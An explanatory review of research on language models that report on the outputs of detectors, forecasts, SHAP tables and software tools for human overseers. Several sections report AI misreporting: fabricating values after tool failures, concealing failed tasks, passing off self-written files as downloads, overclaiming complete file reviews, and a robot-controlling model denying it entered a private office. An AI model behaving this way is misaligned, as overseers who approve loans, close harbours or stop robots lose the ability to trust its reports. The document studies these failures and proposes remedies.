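# Oversight gaps when language models translate the outputs of non-language systems

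## What is the arrangement, and where can it go wrong?

Many of the computer systems that people rely on for decisions output data rather than prose. An object detector returns rectangles and scores, a weather model returns grids of numbers, and a robot controller writes a log. Increasingly, a large language model (a program trained to produce text) turns this output into a few readable sentences for the person in charge, who uses them to decide whether to refuse a loan, close a harbour or stop a robot.

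In what follows, the specialist system is the non-language system, such as a detector, a weather model or a robot controller. Its record is everything it returned or logged, before any language model reworded it. The reporting model is the language model that turns the record into prose, and the report is that prose. The overseer is the person who relies on the report to approve, correct or stop something.

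People want such reports because records are often too long to read. PHREEQC, which simulates the chemistry of water solutions, produces records of up to 846,800 characters (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026, *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*). That is roughly 400 printed pages, and the user may need only a single pH value.

Other records are short but too technical. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) discusses people whom an automated system has turned down for credit, a job or a school place. The standard explanation is a table with entries such as +0.135, which a loan applicant cannot be expected to interpret. Yet Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation, which is often their main means of contesting the decision. A language model can turn the same table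 into a letter. One such letter told an applicant that the 48-month loan term had counted most against the application, and that approved applicants had asked for around 18 months on average.

### Where it is in use

Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the AI company Anthropic released a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard on 27 August 2026. The standard gives AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, a common way to operate physical devices. Each instrument gets a driver, software that translates between computer and device, with simple commands such as "read" to get a temperature or "write" to set one. Users add notes in ordinary language about details that the code does not show, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses this information to produce a reference file on what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust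 and which safety limits apply. The agent then receives operating data from all the connected instruments, monitors results and adjusts settings as conditions change.

Anthropic describes early projects at a handful of laboratories and manufacturers. At the University of Washington, an agent monitors the curves of a qPCR run, a procedure that copies a stretch of DNA through cycles of heating and cooling, and halts it at the right moment. Carnegie Mellon University ran dose-response experiments about three times faster than before. These accounts come from Anthropic and its partners, and they concern speed and integration more than how well an agent interprets instrument output. One case that does concern interpretation comes from the biotechnology company Genentech, where foam in protein samples caused errors and researchers had to guide Claude, Anthropic's language model, to recognise a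 physical failure and not a software bug.

For underwater robots the arrangement is still a proposal, made by Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*. They work at a NATO research centre in Italy that runs sea trials, and in their experience the bottleneck at sea is often the time it takes to understand a vehicle's state. Faults tend to be ambiguous. A process may restart, the acoustic link may degrade, or the sonar that measures speed over the seabed may intermittently fail to detect the bottom. Each event is manageable alone, but the operator has to work out which came first and which were side effects, using logs that several subsystems wrote at different rates. Celi and colleagues propose that a language model write a short chronology and rank the likely causes. Conventional software would still handle control, perception and navigation,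 and any action would still pass through the existing safety checks.

They report no trial of the idea. The use they find most compelling is fault diagnosis, which consists largely of putting events in order and finding causes. But they also list causal and temporal reasoning among the weaknesses of current language models, and they expect this weakness to matter more where events are asynchronous and only partly observed.

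### Four kinds of record

An object detector returns boxes. Each box has a position and size, a class label and a confidence score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) sets out. A tiny invented sample, with corners in pixels:

- person, 0.91, from (120, 40) to (180, 210)
- smoke, 0.34, from (300, 15) to (390, 80)

The scores look like probabilities but often cannot be read that way. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) cites earlier findings that the confidence of modern neural networks often fails to match their actual accuracy. It also notes that common evaluations use a fixed cut-off, such as 0.3 or 0.5, to decide which boxes to keep. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.5 removes the smoke from the sample.

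An empty list shows only that no box scored above the cut-off, not that the detector found the scene empty. By default, detectors score the most likely class and give no explicit probability for background, according to *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026). *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) adds that they give no probability that a given region is unoccupied. The statement "There is no smoke" therefore goes beyond what the list supports.

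The technical entries in the loan example are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values, which measure how much each input feature pushed one prediction up or down. The method averages a feature's contribution over all possible combinations of the other features. An invented credit model with two inputs, loan length and account balance, illustrates the calculation. The model estimates the risk of default at 40% with neither input, 60% with the length alone, 45% with the balance alone, and 70% with both. The length adds 20 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes after the balance, so its SHAP value is the average, 22.5 points or +0.225. The balance adds 5 or 10 points, so its value is +0.075. Together they account for the 30-point rise from 40% to 70%. These values describe the model, not the borrower, so +0.225 means that the length of the loan raised this model's estimate, but doesn't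 establish whether long loans cause people to default.

An ensemble forecast comes from running a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Suppose ten runs give these peak gusts for a harbour, in km/h: 74, 78, 80, 82, 84, 87, 90, 122, 125 and 128. The average is 95, and three runs in ten exceed 120, which gives a probability of 30%. But seven runs peak at 90 or below and three at 122 or above, so a report that gives only the average describes a storm that none of the runs produced.

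The last kind comes from AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, or residues. Every residue receives a confidence score called pLDDT, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold* explains the bands:

| pLDDT | Meaning |
|---|---|
| above 90 | high confidence in the backbone and side chains at that point |
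| 70 to 90 | backbone generally right, side chains less so |
| 50 to 70 | the prediction may be incorrect |
| below 50 | a disordered or unresolved region |

Five neighbouring residues might score 96, 94, 88, 61 and 43. Their average is 76, in the "generally right" band, although two of the five fall below it. The score reflects local accuracy only, as *Fold or flop* stresses. A separate measure, the predicted aligned error, estimates how far two distant parts of the protein may be misplaced relative to each other. pLDDT is also a prediction. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* describes how a dedicated part of the network learned, from experimentally determined structures, to estimate how well a predicted structure would match the real one.

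### The chain and its links

Information passes through six stages: an event in the world, the specialist system's internal state, the record, the part of the record that reaches the reporting model, the report, and the overseer's decision. An error can enter at any step from one stage to the next.

The specialist system's internal state can be wrong about the world, and even a careful report of that state will repeat the error. For example, steam can hide a flame from the camera, or a measurement can arrive late or not at all. The foam at Genentech is another example if the instruments registered an error but not its physical cause.

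Information is lost between the internal state and the record because the system does not return everything it computed. For example, the detector's cut-off keeps faint smoke out of the record. A system can also fail silently, returning a success status but no usable value.

The reporting model seldom receives the whole record. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the surrounding software either pasted the simulator's report into the model's input, removing the middle if needed to stay within 100,000 characters, or saved the report to a file and gave the model an index. For the longest reports, the first method delivers about 12% of the text. Van den Bulck and colleagues deliberately gave their reporting models the SHAP values of only the three most influential features, although the German credit model behind one set of decisions used 17. Celi and colleagues suggest that the language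 model on an underwater vehicle might help choose what to send over the low-bandwidth acoustic link. The operator ashore could then compare the report with the full logs only after the crew had recovered the vehicle.

In the next step, writing the report, a language model can misread a value it received or supply one it never received. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) studies cases in which a tool call fails and the model still reports an outcome it never observed. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, explain that language models are prone to such errors because they generate text by predicting the next word or word fragment, with no built-in way to tell a number that a trusted program calculated from one that merely fits the sentence.

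A grid operator overseeing the system cannot judge a figure without re-running the tool that should have produced it, because the language model presents right and wrong numbers in the same confident format. Rojas and colleagues give the example of a misreported voltage limit that affects the decision about which power plants to run. They propose a verification gate that shows the operator a number only if a trusted tool computed it and it passed explicit checks.

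Researchers can measure some of these links separately. PHREEQC is deterministic, meaning that the same input file always gives the same result, so Zhang and colleagues could re-run every simulation that their agents had set up and ask three things. Did a simulation print the correct value? If so, did the value reach the model? If it did, did the model answer with it? With *p*, *s* and *c* for the three rates, the share of correct answers is

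*p* × *s* × *c* + *u*

where *u* stands for answers that were right although the correct value never reached the model. If each rate were 90%, the product would be only 73%. The final score does not show which link lost the rest, and the remedies differ: a low *p* calls for better simulation inputs, a low *s* or *c* for a change in what the model reads.

### Faithful, complete and accurate

A report is faithful if every statement in it agrees with the record. It is complete if it includes everything in the record that the overseer's decision depends on. It is accurate if its statements are true of the world.

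Suppose the harbour forecast consists of a peak gust of 95 km/h, a storm surge of 0.8 m, 40 mm of rain, and a 30% probability of gusts above 120 km/h. The harbour master has to decide whether to close the port, which depends on the gusts, the surge and the probability, but not on the rain. The storm arrives and the gusts reach 130 km/h.

| Report | Faithful | Complete | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
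| "Gusts will peak at 95 km/h, with a surge of 0.8 m and 40 mm of rain." | Yes | No, the 30% is missing | No |
| "Gusts will peak at 95 km/h, with a surge of 0.8 m and 4 mm of rain. The chance of gusts above 120 km/h is 30%." | No, the rain is wrong | Yes | No |
| "Gusts will peak at 130 km/h." | No | No | Yes, by luck |

Completeness depends on the reader. For the crew that runs the city's storm drains, the second report would be useless, because the one figure they need is wrong. Accuracy is hard to check for probabilities, since one storm is not enough to show that 30% was wrong. Checking it takes many forecasts and a count of how often the event followed. The three properties also need different evidence. Anyone with the record can check faithfulness at once, but the harbour master learns whether the report was accurate only when the storm arrives.

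Studies of language models make similar distinctions. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a judge compares a model's summary with the source document, whether or not the document's claim is true, so a summary that corrects a false claim without saying so is unfaithful. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, measures completeness as the share of total SHAP influence that falls on features the written explanation covers, and reports 94%. This measure is useful, but it weights features by their influence on the model and not by their importance to the reader, so the missing 6% could include the one factor that a patient can change.

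### Reporting on another system, and explaining oneself

In research on explanations, "faithful" has an older and stricter meaning. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to a human reader, and faithful ones, which reflect the model's internal reasoning. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Reports can likewise contain plausible falsehoods, which are statements that sound reasonable but contradict the record.

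Much of that research concerns language models that explain their own answers, which is a harder case. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that an explanation can be faithful only if the decision is separate from the explaining. It also cites findings that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers worse, so the request may change the answer being explained. A model that reports on a separate, finished simulation cannot change it in this way, and a checker can compare the report with the simulation's existing record.

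Some systems fall in between because one model both acts and reports on its actions. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) let Claude models control a simulated robot in situations designed to provoke failures. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although the researchers report that it knew or suspected it had. A log of the robot's position can establish whether the robot went in, but not why.

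## Why do reports say what sounds plausible instead of what the system output?

Letters that explain SHAP values are the best-measured case of a language model reporting on another system. The SHAP values are recorded in a short table, so a checker can compare each claim about the decision with a known entry. Much of this work comes from one group at the University of Antwerp, which found that language models usually copy values correctly, but weaker models often reverse whether a feature counted for or against the decision. Most of these reversals make the decision look better supported than it was.

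### From convincing stories to counted errors

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), Martens, Hinns and colleagues had GPT-4 turn tables of SHAP values into short stories about why a model had made its prediction. They prompted it for a plausible, fluent story and surveyed readers on whether the result convinced them. Lay readers found it convincing in 93.2% of cases and data scientists in 77.8%. Lay readers also answered some comprehension questions better with a story than with a SHAP plot. But five data scientists objected that the stories added assumptions, which one of them called "postulating beyond the facts".

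In one of the printed examples, the loan applicant's record lists the housing as "rent", but in GPT-4's story the applicant lives in "their own house". Readers who are surveyed only on whether a story is convincing have no reason to look for such a mistake.

A year later, *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) counted errors instead of relying on opinions. In its method, a second language model, the extractor, reads the finished report without seeing the SHAP table. For each feature in the report, the extractor records the feature's importance rank, the direction in which it pushed the prediction, and its value for this person. A simple program then compares these entries with the table.

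This yields three scores. Value accuracy is the share of stated values that are correct, sign accuracy the share of directions, and rank accuracy the share of features in the right place. All three use the same formula:

accuracy = *m* / (*n* − *u*)

Here *n* is the number of features scored, *u* is the number with no such claim in the report, and *m* is the number of claims that match the table.

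In the table for the loan applicant with the 48-month term, loan length counted most against the application and account balance came second. Credit history came third and counted in the applicant's favour. A faulty letter might put the balance first and the 48-month term second, and present credit history as a third reason for refusal. Its value accuracy would be 1/1, because the loan term is the only value it gives and is correct. Its sign accuracy would be 2/3, because it gets the direction of credit history wrong. Its rank accuracy would be 1/3, because it swaps the first two features.

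When comparing studies, it matters how each one treats missing claims. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts a missing value as correct. If the imaginary letter had given the wrong loan term and no other value, it would score 0% by the formula above and 67% by the paper's.

An extractor can misread a letter, so its accuracy needs testing. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the features before a model wrote its report, which produced 60 reports with known errors. The extractor flagged all 60 and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct reports by human writers. Van den Bulck and colleagues chose an extractor from xAI, whose models had written none of their letters, because language models tend to favour text from their own family. They checked its work on 100 letters by hand and found 94 extractions fully correct. The errors in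 the other six were three wrong values, one wrong direction, one wrong choice of top features and one missed probability.

He and Martens found that extractors struggled to rank features when a report described their influence only with words such as "slightly" and "minor". A human reader might struggle too, so some recorded rank errors come from vague writing in the reports.

### How often the direction is wrong

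Van den Bulck and colleagues used four public datasets: loan applications from 1970s Germany, a survey of private-sector employees in Saudi Arabia, records of Portuguese secondary-school students, and records of American law students. For each dataset they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and attached an adverse decision to its prediction. The decisions were to refuse credit, deny a promotion, assign remedial classes or reject a law school applicant. They then drew 100 adverse decisions from each dataset and had five language models write letters about each one.

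The prompt contained the person's feature values, comparison figures for people with a favourable decision, the predicted probability and the decision cut-off. It also listed the three features with the largest SHAP values and included a note that a positive value pushes towards the adverse outcome. The reporting models therefore had all the information needed to state the direction of each feature's effect correctly.

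| Reporting model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy, German credit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

All five models copied values well, and nearly every letter contained the right probability. The large differences were in direction and order. GPT-4o mini got more than a quarter of the directions wrong, and about four in ten on the German loans.

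In 86% of the sign errors, the letter presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. A model that merely confused plus and minus would err in both directions. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. The two smallest models produced them for 51–59% of all favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers read the faulty letters and identified two ways these falsehoods arise.

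### Expectation overrides the table

The clearest example comes from the Saudi employees. The random forest predicts who will leave the company, and having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted chance of leaving, so it counts in the employee's favour in the table. GPT-4o mini presented it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases. Its letters included the claim that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That claim can easily lead to treating limited experience as a sign of instability, and the letter then gives the employee a reason for the refusal that reverses the factor's actual effect.

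The German loans contain several values of this kind. Having no checking account, having no known savings and having a credit history labelled "critical" all sound bad, but each lowered the predicted risk. These three values account for 43% of the sign errors on that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, did so in 80–94% of cases, which is still below their overall scores.

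That gap points to a weakness in sign accuracy as a measure, because a model could ignore the table and still score well wherever the table agrees with common sense. To distinguish reading the table from relying on common sense, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave four language models tables with every sign reversed. A faithful report would have kept the reversed signs, saying for example that scoring goals reduced a football team's chance of winning an award. Instead, the models restored between 15% and 31% of the signs to their original direction. The researchers had expected about 4%, based on the models' error rates on ordinary tables.

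In the student data, the models most often "corrected" the effect of the number of classes a student had previously failed. A reversed effect is hardest to explain for this feature, which supports the idea that the models were replacing the table's contents with prior associations. He and Martens describe the same behaviour with a genuine table. A lack of family support had raised one student's predicted chance of success, but the language model wrote that the lack of support had lowered it.

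A related effect appears when a language model both classifies people and explains its own decisions. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared the direction of effect that models reported for each feature with SHAP values computed for the same models. Features that the models reported as positive sometimes had a strongly negative effect. The suggested explanation is that models describe a feature as positive when its name has good associations, regardless of the data. Explaining one's own decisions is a harder problem than reporting on another system, but feature names could distort those reports in the same way, since the prompts contain them too.

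### A refusal calls for a reason

The second mechanism appears when the table offers little support for the decision. In a third of the student cases, all three top features pushed towards passing, yet the model assigned remedial classes. Van den Bulck and colleagues set the cut-off at a 10% predicted chance of failing, so a student with a good record could still land above it. The honest explanation would be that the cut-off is low and that the main features had helped the student.

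Mistral Large and Ministral 14B often described the favourable features as risks instead. Students who had never failed a class received letters with sentences such as "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts as well as their direction. In letters to Saudi employees, it replaced the employee's own value with the most common value among successful employees, then based an explanation on it. It wrote to people who had received job offers from other companies that they "have had limited external offers", and added the incorrect explanation that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role.

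The task itself probably contributes. The model is asked for a coherent account of why the person was refused, and a letter in which every major feature counts in the applicant's favor does not read like an explanation of a refusal. He and Martens, who mainly studied loops in which critic models send a report back for correction, saw a similar tension. In one version of their system, the loop raised average rank accuracy from 90.5% to 96.0%, but when they added a critic that asked for better flow, accuracy fell to 86.0%. Some of the suggestions for smoother text would have made the report depart from the table.

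A credit case shows how the two mechanisms can combine. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, asked Phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to explain why an applicant had a 94% predicted chance of default. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The loan size had by far the largest influence on the prediction (+0.33), but Phi-2's explanation left it out. It attributed the high risk to age, income and the venture, although all three had lowered the estimate.

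Pratama and Tseng conclude that the model's prior knowledge overrode the evidence. The priors they list include that venture lending is speculative, that young borrowers are risky and that high income is good. The prior about venture lending fits the error about the venture, and the one about young borrowers may fit the error about age, since the applicant was 34. The prior about income does not fit, because it would have led Phi-2 to the correct direction. The income error looks more like the second mechanism, with the model using whatever was in the prompt to justify the high risk.

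This is one audited case with a very small model, so it can't establish a failure rate, but it does show that common precautions are not enough. The prompt contained only computed factors and an instruction to translate them without adding inferences, and the model ran with settings that always produce the same text. Pratama and Tseng point out that such settings only ensure that the model repeats the same mistake every time.

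### Why the errors fall unequally on social groups

Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether some groups receive worse explanations than others. They focused on protected attributes, such as sex, age, race and health, on which a decision should not depend. The random forests had not used these attributes, but the profile given to the language model might include them. The researchers therefore produced letters under three conditions: with the true attributes, with the attributes removed, and with one attribute changed and everything else kept the same. The accuracy figures in the table above come from the first condition.

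The work experience error shows how a model can treat groups unequally without reacting to group membership. Among the Saudi employees, 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. Suppose work experience was always the top feature, and GPT-4o mini's only error was to reverse it for nearly everyone with one to five years. The model would then get the top feature right for about half of the women and three quarters of the men. The measured figures were 37% and 70%.

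There was a similar gap between age groups. The direction of the top feature was correct for 34% of employees aged 21–30 and 67% of older ones. Relabelling the young employees as older barely changed accuracy, from 34% to 32%. The gap therefore arose because young employees more often had the value that triggers the error, not because of the age label.

Removing the protected attributes from the prompt therefore does not solve the problem, because the work experience is still there. In the student data, those in poor health were more likely to have three favourable top features (44% against 25%), and so more likely to receive an invented reason. Even with health removed from the prompt, Mistral Large got 83% of the directions right for them, against 92% for students in good health. Ministral 14B got 56% and 75%.

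Removing the attributes even made some letters worse. GPT-4o mini gave false values for outside job offers in 20 of 38 cases without the attributes, up from 6 with them, and value accuracy for women fell from 95.6% to 84.2%. But Ministral 14B did better without the attributes for employees aged 21–30, getting 81% of the directions right compared with 69% with them.

In total, the researchers found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness between groups or conditions. They traced 13 to one of the mechanisms above, but the cause of the other six is unclear. None of the 19 occurred with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, which made too few errors for such differences to appear.

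### What stronger models fix, and what remains

On this evidence, a better reporting model removes most wrong directions and the group differences that come with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive of the five models, cost $7.50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), so a 250-word letter should cost about a cent or less, including the prompt. Such low prices ease Van den Bulck and colleagues' worry that only richer institutions might be able to afford faithful explanations. Privacy is a stronger reason than price to use a small model, because a bank can run it on its own computers without sending applicants' data to another company.

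The models still put some features in the wrong order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked 84.0% of the features correctly on the German loans, and GPT-4.1 ranked 81.0% correctly on the Saudi data. Across the five models, 82% of rank errors involved the right three features in the wrong order, which could lead an applicant to work on the second most important problem first.

A wrong order is less serious than a wrong direction, partly because the order in the table depends on the method that produced it. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, another method for estimating how much each feature contributed. The two methods had eight of their top ten features in common but showed no statistically significant agreement on the order.

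Stronger models also vary in what they include. In letters to law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes wrote that the applicant's race and gender had played no part in the decision. This statement appeared in 38% of letters to non-white applicants and 12% of letters to white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10%, so the label caused the difference in this case.

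The statement was true, but it took up space in a letter limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, and 28.0% when it did not. With race in the prompt, the letters were still faithful but gave these applicants less information about their own cases.

Some additions were false as well as unevenly distributed among students. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 27.9% of letters to students in poor health and 1.8% of letters to the others. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome, although the prompt stated that the random forest had not used it. GPT-4.1 also wrote slightly less positive letters to boys than to girls, and the difference disappeared when the prompt left out the students' sex.

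Removing protected attributes reduces these problems much more than it reduces wrong directions, because the label causes most of these problems. Only the combination of the two most expensive models with the attributes removed showed no significant differences between groups. With 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences.

Larger models do not always follow the record more closely. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* had language models summarise pairs of documents that differed only in one claim, which the model believed in one document but not in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on SHAP directions, faithfully summarised 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with, 32.3 percentage points less than for those it agreed with. The gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

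The proposed explanation is that larger models hold firmer beliefs and have had more training against repeating harmful or false claims. The gap grew most when models were trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, rising from 4.2 to 31.2 points in one large model, Tulu 3 70B. After this training, Tulu silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of the safety-related documents it disagreed with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 1.3% of cases. It refused to write the summary in 46.6%, and an overseer would at least notice a refusal.

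The gap was close to zero where models had no confident belief. This may explain why the same model can do badly on documents about vaccines or social groups but well on loan tables, since few people hold strong views about the effect of a checking account. If so, reports on medical or safety-related records need separate tests, even when the reporting model has done well elsewhere.

But *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in medicine. It gave leading language models reports of clinical trials in which the real treatments had been replaced with unknown words or even toxic substances. When asked which treatment worked better, the models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently. One difference is that these models had to answer a question from the evidence, while those in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* had to restate a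 claim. So neither a model's size nor the record's subject is enough to predict whether the model will report what the record contains or what sounds plausible.

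## What does the report say when the specialist system fails or is wrong?

The loan letters explained tables that were complete and correct, so the errors in them came from the reporting model. But a specialist system can also fail. If it returns nothing usable, for example because a sensor is offline, a faithful report has to include the fact that there is no value. The system may also return a wrong value that looks normal, which a faithful report will repeat.

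Most experiments on these two cases use databases, web search or calculators instead of detectors or robots. The language model is in a similar position, though, because it describes an output it did not produce.

### When there is no usable value

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,024 questions about fictional company systems in 16 areas, such as banking, flights and medical results. Each question asked for one exact value, such as an account balance, that the model had to get by calling a tool. The tool always returned something unusable. Because the accounts and patients were invented, the model could not know the answer from its training.

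A second language model sorted the answers into four groups. Suppose the user asks for a balance and the tool returns a success status with the value "#Zx!!". The possible answers are:

- Honest report: the model gives no balance and explains that the account service returned an unreadable value.
- Unfaithful refusal: "I am not able to access account balances." This is false, because the tool exists to provide them.
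- Hedged answer: "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted."
- Fabrication: "The current balance is $4,182.30." Presenting "#Zx!!" as the balance without a warning also counts.

Sethi and colleagues call unfaithful refusals and fabrications dishonest. They base this label only on the answer and the tool's output, without judging intent. One of the 5,111 responses was hedged.

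The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, and the 688 questions that clearly fell within the tool's stated purpose. The prompt resembled one a company might use and included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned. With this prompt, 14.10% of answers were dishonest, but the rate depended heavily on the type of failure.

| Failure type | What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
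|---|---|---|
| Server error | error status with a code | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error status | 0.0% |
| Redacted | success status, "[REDACTED]" instead of the value | 45.3% |
| Corrupted | success status, unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Stale | success status, outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Wrong structure | success status, required field missing | 14.0% |
| Empty | success status, no data | 8.1% |
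| Truncated | success status, text cut off before the value | 3.5% |

Only the first two of the eight failures are signalled. The model reported every signalled failure honestly, but it had to infer the others. It did worst when something other than the value appeared in its place.

The overall rate of 14.10% is an average over eight equally common failure types, so a real system could do much better or worse. The rates also combine invented values with repeated placeholders, although a reader would probably notice a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" in place of a balance, but not an invented balance such as $4,182.30.

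The instruction to rely on the tool was only part of the problem, since 10.17% of answers were still dishonest without it. Sethi and colleagues also tested the standard prompts of three popular software kits for building agents, and about 12% to 25% of answers were dishonest. They checked the prompts of nine such kits, and none included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

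### A line for reporting failure

The remedy is a short instruction at the end of the prompt. Before answering, the model must write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", choosing FAILED if the tool returned no usable value. That includes errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. The instruction reduced dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. It improved the answers to 92 questions and made one worse.

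Two other instructions told the model to check the tool's output but gave it no alternative to answering, and 4.51% and 6.54% of answers were still dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit option to report failure. But their wording for this option also lists most of the failure types in the test, so it may work less well on failures it doesn't list.

Software could also use a simple text search to hold back any answer without a status line. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its answer was honest in at least 99.69% of cases, but when it left out the line, it fabricated a value almost half the time.

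Every tool output in the test was unusable, so the test could not measure how often the model would write FAILED above a usable value. The figures for the status line come from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Three other models also fabricated more often when the prompt told them to rely on the tool, and the smaller ones had higher rates. The model that judged the answers came from the same family as the main model, and one person checked a sample of 30 labels it assigned.

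### Silent failures in live services

The tools in that experiment were imitations, but real services fail silently too. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly altered queries to commercial data services from 27 vendors. One service searches for people by job level. The query "vp" found 28,417 people. The service did not recognise "vice_president", but it returned zero results instead of an error message.

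Twelve language models used such services for ordinary tasks. They detected the resulting silent failures in 12% of cases. In 41% they told the user that no matching data existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. Saying that no data exists is the same mistake as reporting "There is no smoke" when a detector returns an empty list.

An empty result may at least make a careful reader suspicious. When Li and colleagues wrote a company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the size filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no filter. A report based on this result would give a believable number that wasn't limited by company size.

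The vendors could prevent many of these failures. When a service published its rules in a form that software can check, all 111 invalid queries produced an error. When the rules appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 invalid queries failed without producing an error. Adding a machine-readable list of permitted terms eliminated one mistake that the models had made in all 88 attempts. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the vendors.

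For a specialist system, the equivalent would be software that checks each output before it reaches the reporting model and replaces any empty or malformed value with an error. Silent failures would then become signalled failures, which Gemini 2.5 Flash handled well.

### Failures that the model conceals

An error message doesn't always lead to an honest report, though. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible to complete as requested because of broken tools, missing files or irrelevant documents. They call a final report "upward deception" if it presents a task as successful when the log shows that it failed. The term comes from organisational research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. As with dishonesty above, the definition does not require intent.

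When the tool for reading a file was broken, the models failed to mention the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In another set of tasks, the requested file was unreadable but a similarly named one was in the same folder. The models used the second file without telling the user in 53.6% of cases.

The most elaborate concealment occurred when a user asked for a file that did not exist online. In 45.0% of cases, the model wrote a file itself and passed it off as the download. GPT-5 also wrote substitute files, but it labelled them as synthetic, so Guo and colleagues counted it as honest. In a medical example, the log contained the line "Dose found: None", but the model then gave the user a specific dose.

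These rates differ sharply from the 0% that Sethi and colleagues found for signalled failures, probably in part because of the required answer format. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks required the model to pick one of several options or return only a data structure, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When they removed this requirement for three models, the share of failures that went unreported fell from 87.5–95.0% to 47.5–72.5%. Explicit instructions not to guess and to report problems also helped, but between 25% and 50% of failures still went unreported.

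*Failure-Transparent Agents* supports this explanation with evidence from some newer models. It gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, and people labelled all 3,600 responses. Without special instructions, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% when the user demanded that the model choose between fixed options. It was also high when the user asked the model to hide the failure, but close to zero when the request was neutral or urgent.

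A general instruction to be transparent lowered the overall rate to 9.3%. Requiring four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) lowered it to 0.8%. The share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%, so the lower rate did not come from models refusing to help. Like the status-line experiment, this one had no successful tool calls for comparison.

The report's design therefore matters as much as the error message. If a form requires the peak gust in km/h and accepts only a number, the reporting model is more likely to invent one when the forecast fails.

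### Claims about work that was not done

The specialist system may work perfectly while the reporting model reads only part of its output. An overseer who reads "I checked all the logs and found no fault" needs to know whether the model did check them all. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested claims of this kind with five file reviews, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The tools worked, and all the files fitted within each model's input limit. The researchers hid one to four defects in each set of files and recorded what the models read.

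Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if even one distinctive line from it reached the model. Even under this lenient rule, 12 models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the final response explicitly claimed that the review was complete, which they call overclaiming. In another 27.5%, it did not mention the unread files. These two rates combined ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

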